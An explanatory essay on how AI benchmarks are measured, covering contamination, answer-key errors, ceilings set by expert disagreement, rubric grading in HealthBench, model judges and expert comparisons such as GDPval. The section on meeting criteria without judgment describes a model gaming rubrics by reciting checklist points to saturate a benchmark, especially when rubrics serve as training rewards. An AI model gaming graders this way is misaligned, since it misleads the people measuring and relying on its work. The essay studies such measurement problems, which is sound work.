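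Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs. Epoch AI suspects that the model Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified. A model with web search may find a page where someone has posted the questions with their answers, even if it never trained on them.

One way to check for contamination is to write new questions after the model's training has ended. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This is not a lookup task, but the original flaws and their solutions may have appeared in training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39.0% on flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination could explain part of these drops, but the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

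Keeping some of the original questions private avoids that problem, because the public and private questions should be equally hard. FACTS does this with about half of its recall questions, and Kaggle, a separate Google-owned platform, runs all the tests. If a model did much better on the public half, contamination would be the most likely explanation.

### Errors in the answer key

Even a model that knew every fact and had seen none of the questions would probably score below 100%, because some answers in the key are wrong. After finishing SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of its questions to a third annotator, whose answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. They then checked the 56 mismatches by hand. The automatic grader had made a mistake in 15 of them, and the annotator had given an incomplete answer or misread a source in 13. They traced the other 28 to faults in the benchmark,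 so they estimated its error rate at about 3%.

Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Reputable sources disagreed on others, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A few had two correct answers, such as one about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

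Suppose 1% of the answers in the key are plainly wrong and another 2% of the questions have two good answers with only one listed. A perfect answerer would score 97% if it failed all of these questions, but it could expect about 98%, since it would give the listed answer to about half of the questions that have two.

Haas and colleagues found many more problems when they cleaned up SimpleQA. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left, and they dropped 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Their standard was stricter than Wei and colleagues', since a question can have conflicting sources and still have the right answer in the key. They had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which tends to raise the share of questions with errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and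 models get 60% of the other 970 right but are marked wrong on all 30. Keeping only the failures leaves 388 sound questions and the 30 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 3% to 7%. Benchmark makers who select for difficulty, as most now do, therefore need to check their answer keys more carefully.

Dropping the 145 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5. Haas and colleagues then added acceptable ranges to the numerical answers. For instance, the key gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, and the old grader had marked 8,333 wrong. The ranges raised the score to 58.4. Together, the two corrections added more than four points without any change to the model. The researchers then removed 73 questions that the leading models all got right, and the score fell to 55.6.

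Errors in the answer key also make a nearly perfect score suspicious. To score 99% on the original SimpleQA, a model would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key. It might match them by luck on the ambiguous questions, because it had learned from the same unreliable web pages, or because it had seen the key.

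## What expert disagreement does to the highest possible score

Faults in SimpleQA's answer key take only a few points off the highest possible score, because nearly every question has one true answer that a careful checker can find. The answer key for a judgment benchmark usually comes from experts, who may disagree even when they have read the same facts. If the key records one expert's view and the model gives another's, the model loses the point, even if a third of the profession would agree with the model. The agreement ceiling is the highest score a perfect answerer could expect under such a key.

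### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a benchmark asks whether a builder's five-week delay was reasonable, and 70% of construction lawyers would say yes and 30% no. The benchmark's makers pick one lawyer at random and use that lawyer's answer as the key. Even a model that knew exactly how the profession divides could do no better than answer yes, which would have a 70% chance of matching the key.

The makers could instead ask three lawyers and use the majority answer. All three say yes with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority says yes 78.4% of the time. Few benchmarks consist only of such items, so the table also gives the ceiling for a benchmark in which half the items are like this one and the experts are unanimous on the other half.

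| Source of the key | Ceiling on the 70/30 items | Ceiling on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 70% | 85% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 89.2% |
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 91.8% |
| Majority of 25 | 98% | 99% |

The lawyers disagree just as much in the last row as in the first. The highest possible score rises because a large panel's majority is easier to predict. The benchmark's makers can therefore raise it by paying for more labels, except on items where the profession is evenly split.

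*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the general formula for the lowest possible error when the answer key holds one random person's answer. For each item, it is 1 minus the share of people who choose the most popular answer, and for the whole benchmark, it is the average over the items. In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019), for example, people compared pairs of paths linking one concept to another and said which was more natural. A model that always gave the majority preference would have scored 70.1%.

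Disagreement also pushes models' scores closer together. If a model sides with the majority on a fraction *a* of the 70/30 items, it scores 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*), or 0.3 + 0.4*a*, against one expert's labels. A model that finds the majority view 90% of the time scores 66%, and one that finds it 60% of the time scores 54%, so a 30-point difference in skill becomes a 12-point difference in score. Expert disagreement therefore helps explain why scores on judgment tasks stay low, but it also makes judgment benchmarks worse at separating models.

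### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

Researchers often use the rate at which people agree with each other as the limit for a model's score, but this sets the limit too low. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed this limit as its main hypothesis. Two random lawyers both say yes 49% of the time and both say no 9% of the time, so a second lawyer would score only 58% against the first one's answers, 12 points below the 70% ceiling.

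A model that scores 65% by predicting the most common opinion among lawyers would outscore that lawyer. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that this can produce misleading reports of superhuman performance, because the people give their own opinions while the model predicts the most common one. A model can also learn the habits of whoever wrote the answer key. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that the usual limit did not hold on a set of brain recordings labelled by a single team. The models could learn to reproduce that team's judgment, regardless of how other raters would have labelled the recordings.

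Few benchmarks have enough labels per question to show how experts are really split. If lawyers are split 70/30 on a question, three chosen at random will all give the same answer 37% of the time, which makes the question look undisputed. On average, the most popular answer gets 79% of the three labels, so a ceiling calculated directly from the counts is nine points too high. GoEmotions, a dataset of short comments labelled by emotion, has about 3.4 labels per comment. With seven categories, Inoshita's estimates of the highest possible accuracy ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on the statistical method. The only conclusion that held across all the methods tried was that at least about a third of a typical classifier's errors were unavoidable.

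### Why experts disagree

Bowman and Dahl distinguish three causes of disagreement: careless labels, unclear instructions, and legitimate differences of interpretation. The cause matters because benchmark designers can correct careless labels and supply missing context, whether that means clearer instructions or facts the question left out.

Careless errors can be common even where nothing is open to interpretation. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations. AI reviewers flagged 279 of its 1,047 test items (26.6%) as likely errors, such as a value wrongly extracted from the patient's notes, and physicians agreed in all seven reviews they carried out. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that, in medical answers, individual annotators often overlooked factual errors that an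 adjudicator later confirmed.

Missing context can make a question impossible to answer. For *Medmarks* (2026), a physician checked samples from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One MedQA question depended on a heart tracing that was missing. Two doctors could guess differently about what the tracing showed, then agree once they saw it.

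Other disagreements remain no matter how many facts are added. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most US speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes, even though both sides know what is in a burrito.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) tested whether doctors disagree mostly because medicine is uncertain. It used 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers to health questions met stated criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. A separate group consensus had already classified some of the questions by type of uncertainty.

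| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as much when information was missing, but no more than usual when the medical question was genuinely ambiguous, possibly because doctors who cannot agree on a diagnosis still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. These categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments. Most of the rest was specific to the case. Some of it may be inconsistency, but no physician judged the same case twice, so there is no way to measure how much.

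The ceiling for these cases is also uncertain, because 94.1% of them had only two physicians. If physicians were split in the same proportion on every case, a 22.5% chance of disagreement would imply a split of about 87 to 13, and the highest possible rate of agreement with one physician would be about 87%. If they were unanimous on some cases and evenly divided on the rest, the highest possible rate would be 77.5%. This limit applies to any grader of the chatbot's answers, whether a person or a program.

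### Benchmarks with many labels per item

Human label variation is disagreement between annotators that reflects real differences in how people read an item. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured it with ChaosNLI, a dataset for which they collected 100 labels on each of 4,645 items. Most items come from two sources, SNLI and MNLI, and give a short context and ask whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. From these sources, the researchers chose only items on which three of the original five annotators had agreed.

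With 100 new labels per item, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, the context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". On another item about a person gliding with a parachute, the 100 annotators split 50 to 50. Because the researchers had picked contested items, the changes affected only about 4% to 5% of the full test sets.

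Nie and colleagues then asked a new crowd to label 200 items from each source, again with 100 labels per item, and compared the majority label for each item with both keys.

| MNLI items | Score against the old key | Score against the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh crowd's majority | 66% | 86% |
| Best model of 2020 | 67% | 64% |

Under the old key, the model seemed to match the crowd. The new key raised the crowd's score by 20 points and lowered the model's, leaving the model 22 points behind. A low ceiling can therefore hide a real weakness in the model as well as create an apparent one. Even against the new key, the crowd missed 14% of the items. Two groups of 100 people would almost never reach different majorities on an item that splits opinion 70/30, so many of the missed items must have been close to evenly split.

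Later datasets cover more kinds of judgment but have fewer labels. Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for systems that predict how people's judgments differ, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest one, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and the kind of inference in ChaosNLI. In one item, four annotators rated how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" matches "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the average, 1.25, is more than two points from every rating.

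Four annotators also explained their labels for the inference items and later judged whether each explanation was valid, which provides a way to tell variation from error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these data to develop a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several individual ones. Combining the labels makes sense in the first case.

Expert disagreement is already a problem for measuring current models on word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on a corrected benchmark. The best scored 95.6%, and the three leading model families were statistically indistinguishable. Three lexicographers had independently reviewed 363 hard or suspicious items, and all three chose the same sense for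 only 35.5%. For example, in "no evidence the jury was driven by passion", two read "evidence" in its everyday sense and one in its legal sense.

When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that differ only slightly, full agreement rose to 63.1%. Part of the rise came from having fewer options (an average of 4.2, down from 7.7), but agreement still rose substantially after a correction for chance. A top model agreed with the lexicographers about as well as they agreed with each other on the merged senses, but significantly less on the finer ones. Disagreement among the experts therefore does not explain all of the model's errors on the hard items.

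### The ceiling as a theorem

Majumdar proves a ceiling of this kind for any generative model. It is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the input removes. X is the input, such as the contract and the question about the delay, and Y is the target answer. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

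The proof follows the information through the model. The model turns X into an internal representation, T, and turns T into its output, Ŷ. Whatever the output reveals about the target has to come from T, and T has to get it from X. Processing can lose information about Y along the way but cannot create any, which mathematicians call the data-processing inequality:

I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Dividing by H(Y) shows that no model can exceed R*, whatever its size or design.

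R* differs from the maximum score. In the half-contested benchmark, suppose the answers are yes and no equally often, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, and the key holds one expert's label. The input removes all the uncertainty on the unanimous items but leaves 0.88 bits on the 70/30 items. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.44 bits and R* is 0.56, while the highest possible accuracy is 85%.

The remaining 0.44 is the sum of δr, the part due to missing facts, and δu, the part due to taste. Majumdar defines them by dividing the missing context into C_r, which someone could supply, and C_u, which has no fixed value:

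- Resolvable gap: δr = I(C_r;Y | X)/H(Y)
- Subjective gap: δu = I(C_u;Y | X, C_r)/H(Y)

The vertical bar means "given", so the first formula measures only what the missing facts would add for someone who already has the input. The whole 0.44 is resolvable if the lawyers disagree only because they haven't seen the weather records, and subjective if they have all the records but weigh them differently. Majumdar also proves that a search, a document or a follow-up question can raise R* by at most δr.

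### Where the theory draws its line

The theorem is sound for a given target, but its result depends on the target chosen. Majumdar makes this point about computer code. Many different programs meet the same specification, so no model could reliably reproduce one particular program, yet R* is 1 if every program that passes the tests counts as correct. Likewise, if a well-argued yes and a well-argued no on the delay both earn full marks, the 70/30 split no longer limits the score. The ceiling applies to matching one expert's verdict, which may not be what a client needs from a legal adviser.

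Majumdar's theory also divides tasks differently from the split between lookup and judgment. Its "ideally verifiable" class includes both factual questions and medical diagnosis, even though diagnosis requires judgment whenever the doctor must decide before all the results are in. The theory implies that low scores on diagnosis can in principle be fixed, which may be too hopeful, since doctors with the same results can disagree.

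Disagreement can also keep the highest possible score low on lookup tasks. For the search queries in Natural Questions, Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 36% of the short-answer annotations differed significantly from the majority answer. *TyDi QA* (2020) notes that a single person scores 57 on the short answers, on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Combining 25 people's annotations raised the estimate of human performance by about 15 points. Even marking a factual answer takes some judgment. For *PEDANTS* (2024), pairs of annotators checked 6,626 short answers that did not exactly match the key and disagreed on 12.1% of them.

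The theory is also hard to apply to a particular benchmark. Majumdar acknowledges that R* cannot be observed directly, and estimating it from a handful of labels runs into the problem that Inoshita describes. The split also has no separate term for carelessness, so an expert's careless mistake looks like a subjective difference unless someone removes it first.

### Three ways to handle contested items

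Benchmark makers can drop the items on which experts disagree, score models against the whole spread of expert answers, or accept several answers. This choice can change the measured gap between lookup and judgment more than a new model would. Suppose a model scores 95% on a lookup benchmark. On a judgment benchmark where experts are unanimous on half the items and split 70/30 on the rest, it gets 95% of the unanimous items right and sides with the majority on 80% of the others.

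| Scoring method | Highest possible score | Model's score | Gap from lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one expert | 85% | 78.5% | 16.5 points |
| Match the majority of five | 91.8% | 82.6% | 12.4 points |
| Drop the contested items | 100% | 95% | None |
| Match the spread of answers | 100% | 83.5% | 11.5 points |
| Accept either answer | 100% | 97.5% | −2.5 points |

The fourth row assumes that the model is certain of its answers to the unanimous items and 90% confident on the others. Its score on an item is 100% minus the share of its probability that would have to move to match the experts' split, so an answer of 90% yes and 10% no loses 20 points when 70% of the experts say yes and 30% say no.

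Dropping items works well when a faulty question causes the disagreement. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three US physicians reviewed every MedQA test question. They found that 3.8% lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong label and 0.7% had several good answers. Removing these questions raised the accuracy of Google's Med-Gemini from 91.1% to 91.8%, and a looser rule that removed up to 20.9% of the questions raised it to 92.9%. Faulty and contested questions therefore explained only a small part of the model's shortfall from 100%.

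Disagreements with the answer key may matter more in a set selected for difficulty. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports on 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had missed according to the key. The practising clinicians who answered them matched the key only 50.7% to 58.8% of the time, though the questions may also have been hard for them. If the experts' differences are legitimate, dropping the contested questions raises the highest possible score by removing questions that require judgment.

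Scoring against the spread of answers keeps those items and gives a model credit for predicting disagreement. Script concordance tests in medical education are similar, giving partial credit for answers that only some of an expert panel chose. Scoring against the spread can widen the measured gap between models and people. Nie and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with the 100 labels on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. No model came closer than 0.2, while two separate crowds were 0.04 to 0.07 apart. On the MNLI items, the models did no better than a guess that gave every answer equal probability. Models that were good at picking the majority answer were not reliably good at matching the spread. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method, as in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). However, it measures how well a model predicts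 opinion, and a lawyer can give good advice without being a good judge of what colleagues think.

Accepting several answers suits questions with many possible responses, only some of them good. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) reports that, in a contest for factual question answering, people judged 13% of the answers that didn't match the answer key to be definitely correct. At that rate, a system that scored 50% under the key would gain 6.5 points if those answers counted. On a yes-or-no question, however, accepting both answers gives every model full marks.

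A better approach is to ask the experts which answers they would accept. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that making people choose one option can create disagreement. Suppose 40% of the lawyers think only yes is defensible and 60% think either answer is. If half of the second group choose yes when they have to pick one, theVOTES split 70/30, even though every lawyer would accept yes and 60% would accept no. Under a rule that accepts any answer the expert finds defensible, a model that answers yes scores 100% on this item and a model that answers no scores 60%. Nobody can work out these acceptance rates from a published 70/30 split, because the split would be the same if 70% of the lawyers accepted only yes and 30% accepted only no.

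## Grading judgment with rubrics, model judges and expert comparisons

Nobody can write an answer key that lists every acceptable legal memo or sales forecast, so benchmark makers grade open-ended work with rubrics, model judges or expert comparisons. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that graders check the answer against. A model judge is an AI model that grades the answer. In an expert comparison, an expert sees two pieces of work, one by a model and one by another expert, and picks the better one without being told who made them. Many benchmarks combine these methods, for example by having a model apply a rubric that people wrote.

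### From a rubric to a score

Suppose the builder in the warehouse dispute asks two AI models whether the five-week delay was reasonable, and each gives an answer that a lawyer could defend. The first says it probably was, since the contract excuses reasonable delay, storms stopped work for three weeks and late steel explains the rest. It also tells the builder to find the steel delivery note, because the case is much weaker if the steel came on time. The second cites the same clause and asks for the same note, but gives no view yet. It adds that the builder should find out how late similar warehouses usually are.

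| Criterion | Points | Answer with a verdict | Answer without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the clause on reasonable delay | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Links the storms to the length of the delay | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Asks for the steel delivery note | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Considers what is usual in the trade | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives a verdict before the steel date is known | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | 17 available | 8 (47%) | 12 (71%) |

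The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, adds up the points and divides the total by 17, the score of a perfect answer. Another lawyer, who thinks clients pay for a decision, might replace the last criterion with "leaves the client without a provisional view", also worth −6. The answer with a verdict would then score 82% and the other 35%. The ranking depends on which lawyer wrote the rubric, because the two disagree about what good advice is.

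Rubrics also tend to favour longer answers, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Adding a sentence about trade custom to the first answer would earn three more points, and extra material loses no points unless a negative criterion covers it.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench grades medical answers with rubrics. It has 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The model being tested replies to the last message in each conversation. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score compares the reply's total points with the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for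 evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grading agreed with physicians' about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That standard is not very high, since HealthBench's physicians often disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas found the most disagreement on answers of middling quality, though they consider part of this pattern mechanical.

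An OpenAI chart gives scores for the full benchmark, a subset of hard conversations, and a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians validated.

| Model | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.1% | 40.3% | 96.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

Even GPT-4o scored almost 89% on the consensus criteria, and the smaller GPT-5 model did slightly better than the larger one. GPT-5 earned less than half the points on the hard conversations. The same benchmark can therefore look nearly saturated or far from saturated, depending on which part is reported. Models may do better on the consensus criteria because physicians agree on them, or because those criteria are more basic. The chart isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

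Newer models do not always score higher. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at 55.6%, or 57.0% after adjusting for length, about ten points below GPT-5's score from the previous year. GPT-5.6 is unlikely to know less medicine. Its replies averaged only 1,764 characters, and shorter replies usually meet fewer criteria, so brevity may explain much of the drop.

OpenAI later built HealthBench Professional from tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. About a third of its examples come from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* from Becker's Physician Leadership. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, or 59.0% inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7%. The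 best score on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* is now about 0.7 out of 1.

The physicians earned less than half the points on rubrics that doctors had written, so it's hard to read a low score as a lack of judgment. Some of the physicians may have left out things that a busy colleague wouldn't need to hear, in which case the rubrics partly measure thoroughness in writing.

### Meeting the criteria without the judgment

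Writing the rubric for the delay question takes legal judgment, because someone has to decide that the steel date matters more than trade custom and that an early verdict is a fault. But the finished rubric is only a list of points to check, and a model could earn most of them by always citing the clause, asking for documents and avoiding a firm view. It might then saturate the benchmark without being able to tell which fact matters most in an unfamiliar dispute. This risk grows when developers also use rubrics as training rewards.

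Rubrics can miss serious errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) into medical answers and tested whether rubric scores distinguished the altered answers from the originals. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria produced fewer ties between the two versions (correlation −0.31), but the number of criteria had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the scores separated originals from altered answers. A rubric penalises an invented drug dose only if one of its criteria covers it, even when a doctor could object to the dose on sight.

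Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page describes a separate legal benchmark that now gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion. The rule is needed because work can meet every criterion and still be unusable.

The criteria can also be faulty. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria for bundling several requirements together and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid. If one criterion requires both the contract clause and the delivery note, an answer with only the clause gets no credit for that criterion. These percentages are rough, because the number of bundled criteria detected depended strongly on which model checked them. *GAPS* (2025) also criticizes the weights, because physicians set them by hand without explaining why one point matters more than another. It derives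 its criteria from medical guidelines, which gives each one a stated basis but helps less where the guidelines don't settle the case.

The usual defence of rubrics is that a good one records what experts look for. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists behaviours that OpenAI's health evaluations should reward, including recognising when more context is needed and explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence. HealthBench's criteria also differ from one conversation to the next, so a model that hasn't seen them has to work out what matters to each patient. That is a large part of what people mean by clinical judgment. GPT-4o's score of zero on the hard conversations suggests that general good habits are not enough.

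*Health-SCORE* (2026) provides evidence that fits both views. It used rubric-based guidance to improve GPT-5's answers to HealthBench questions. The score for context awareness rose from 0.23 to 0.50, while accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. The guidance may have helped GPT-5 use an ability it already had, or just helped it include what the rubric rewards. Testing GPT-5 on cases where following the guidance would make the answer worse could help distinguish these explanations.

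Rubric writers can make criteria more precise, but precise criteria leave less room for judgment. In *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, experts tied the criteria to events that a grader can verify in the transcript or the finished files. The experts also wrote the guidance that the AI agents follow, so a high score shows that an agent can carry out an expert's written judgment, but is weaker evidence that the agent could manage without that guidance. Vaguer criteria, such as "does not overstate certainty", an example from *ExecRubrics* (2026), leave more room for judgment, but a person or model must interpret them for every answer.

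A high score on an unseen rubric is therefore good evidence that a model's answer covers the points experts thought to list, but weaker evidence that the rest of the answer is sound.

### Models as judges

Having physicians grade 5,000 conversations for every new model would be expensive, so most large benchmarks of this kind use a model as the judge. The judge receives the task, the answer and often a rubric or source documents. It either marks each criterion as met or unmet, or picks the better of two answers.

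Researchers worry that these judges favour longer answers, whichever answer comes first, or text in their own style. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng whose title states that language models "recognize and favor their own generations". *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) hides each competitor's identity and balances the order in which the judge sees them. *WorkFactory* (2026) also instructs its judge never to infer a system's identity from its style. Balancing the order cancels out a preference for the first answer on average, but an instruction can't guarantee that a judge will ignore a familiar style.

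Length is harder to correct for, because a longer medical answer may really be more complete. *MDIA* (2026) tested a diagnostic system on HealthBench Professional and found that the system's answers averaged 4,383 characters, although valid clinical answers often take 2,000 to 3,000. Telling the system to write less raised its score with GPT-5.4 as the judge and lowered it with Gemini. A fixed length penalty would therefore help or hurt the same system depending on which model is the judge. *MDIA* recommends using several judges and having clinicians check a sample.

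Judges also disagree on individual items. *Joules-to-GDP* compared three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as judges of professional work, and each pair gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. Even when the judges agreed, they may have shared a bias, such as favouring neatly formatted work.

Average scores are steadier than grades on individual criteria because random disagreements between judges mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria. *Health-SCORE* graded the same GPT-5 systems with GPT-4.1 and then with o3, and the average scores on all five measures differed by less than 0.012. Averaging does not remove a bias that the judges share, however. Both judges were OpenAI models grading an OpenAI model, so this check could not rule out a preference for the company's own style.

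### Comparing a model's work with an expert's

GDPval relies on expert comparisons instead of a list of criteria. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work products, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour.

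For each task, the researchers took three outputs from each model and had three people grade each output, giving nine comparisons per model. If a model wins four, ties one and loses four, its win rate is 44% but its rate of wins or ties is 56%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both figures. Whether a headline says models beat or trail experts can depend on which figure it uses.

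Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original test, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. These figures measure only how one deliverable compares with another. Both may be poor, and the better one may still contain a serious mistake. A losing deliverable can also be usable. When new experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work "acceptable but subpar". They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and 23% of the time they judged the model's version to be better after all.

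Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with a human 66% of the time. The five-point gap understates how much the automated grader could improve, because a grader that always chose the answer most experts prefer would agree with a human more often than two humans agree with each other. If there were no ties and every comparison split the experts in the same proportion, that grader would agree with a human about 82% of the time, 16 points above OpenAI's grader.

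Human judges have biases too. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did well on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that attractive layouts may win points even when the content is no better. Telling GPT-5 to check its files and fix formatting errors raised its win rate by five percentage points. The graders could sometimes guess which model had made a deliverable, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

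GDPval tests judgment about quality more than judgment under ambiguity, because its prompts give the full context. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these versions and had difficulty identifying the information it needed.

Patwardhan and colleagues expected GDPval to resist saturation because stronger models could replace the human baseline. Artificial Analysis now takes a similar approach in GDPval-AA, which compares models with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings. On the standard scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order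 of these three means little. Elo has no maximum score, but the leading models can still have similar ratings.

### Why a Berkeley test gave scores below 25%

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,490 job tasks in 55 fields. Over 250 experts contributed to the tasks, which are based on projects they had already completed. The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (July 2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) both covered the benchmark.

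GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.2, which equalled or beat experts in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, so the low score isn't due to an older model. The most important difference is what counts as success. In GDPval, a model needs to do at least as well as one person, who may make mistakes. In Agents' Last Exam, it must pass every check against an expert's reference, so small failure rates add up, as they do for long answers in FACTS. A model that passes each of ten independent checks 90% of the time will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Many tasks also have a gate, such as a rule that a machining tool must not collide with anything, and a model that fails it scores zero.

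With partial credit, Codex averaged about 42% overall, with 64.7% on the easiest group of tasks, 36.0% on a broad group and 11.2% on the hardest. Strict pass marks also keep scores low on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a tax benchmark, where the best model meets a 95% rubric threshold in 10.8% of attempts.

The tasks also differ. Sun and colleagues say theirs typically take hours to weeks, and many need specialist software with a graphical interface. GDPval's tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and it excludes work that depends on proprietary software. Sun and colleagues also chose one group of 38 tasks to be hard enough that most agents complete none of them.

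Both tests cover professional work, but only Agents' Last Exam excludes tasks with open-ended results. Sun and colleagues would reject "design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objectively checkable target, but accept reproducing a particular game whose maps and characters a program can compare. They avoid model judges wherever a fixed check is possible. The lower scores therefore come from the more checkable test, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the usual claim about judgment.

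Judgment may still matter in reaching a result that can be checked. Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of Claude Code's failures with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They blame a lack of specialist knowledge, but deciding how to tackle an unfamiliar project also takes judgment.

Scores had risen a good deal by November 2026. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4% on a revised set of 122 tasks. LLMReference's *Agents' Last Exam* records an average of 75.8%, also with partial credit, that Google DeepMind reported that month. Pass rates had roughly doubled from July's 24%, though part of that rise may come from the change of tasks. Comparing July's pass rate with the 75.8% average would wrongly suggest that performance had tripled.

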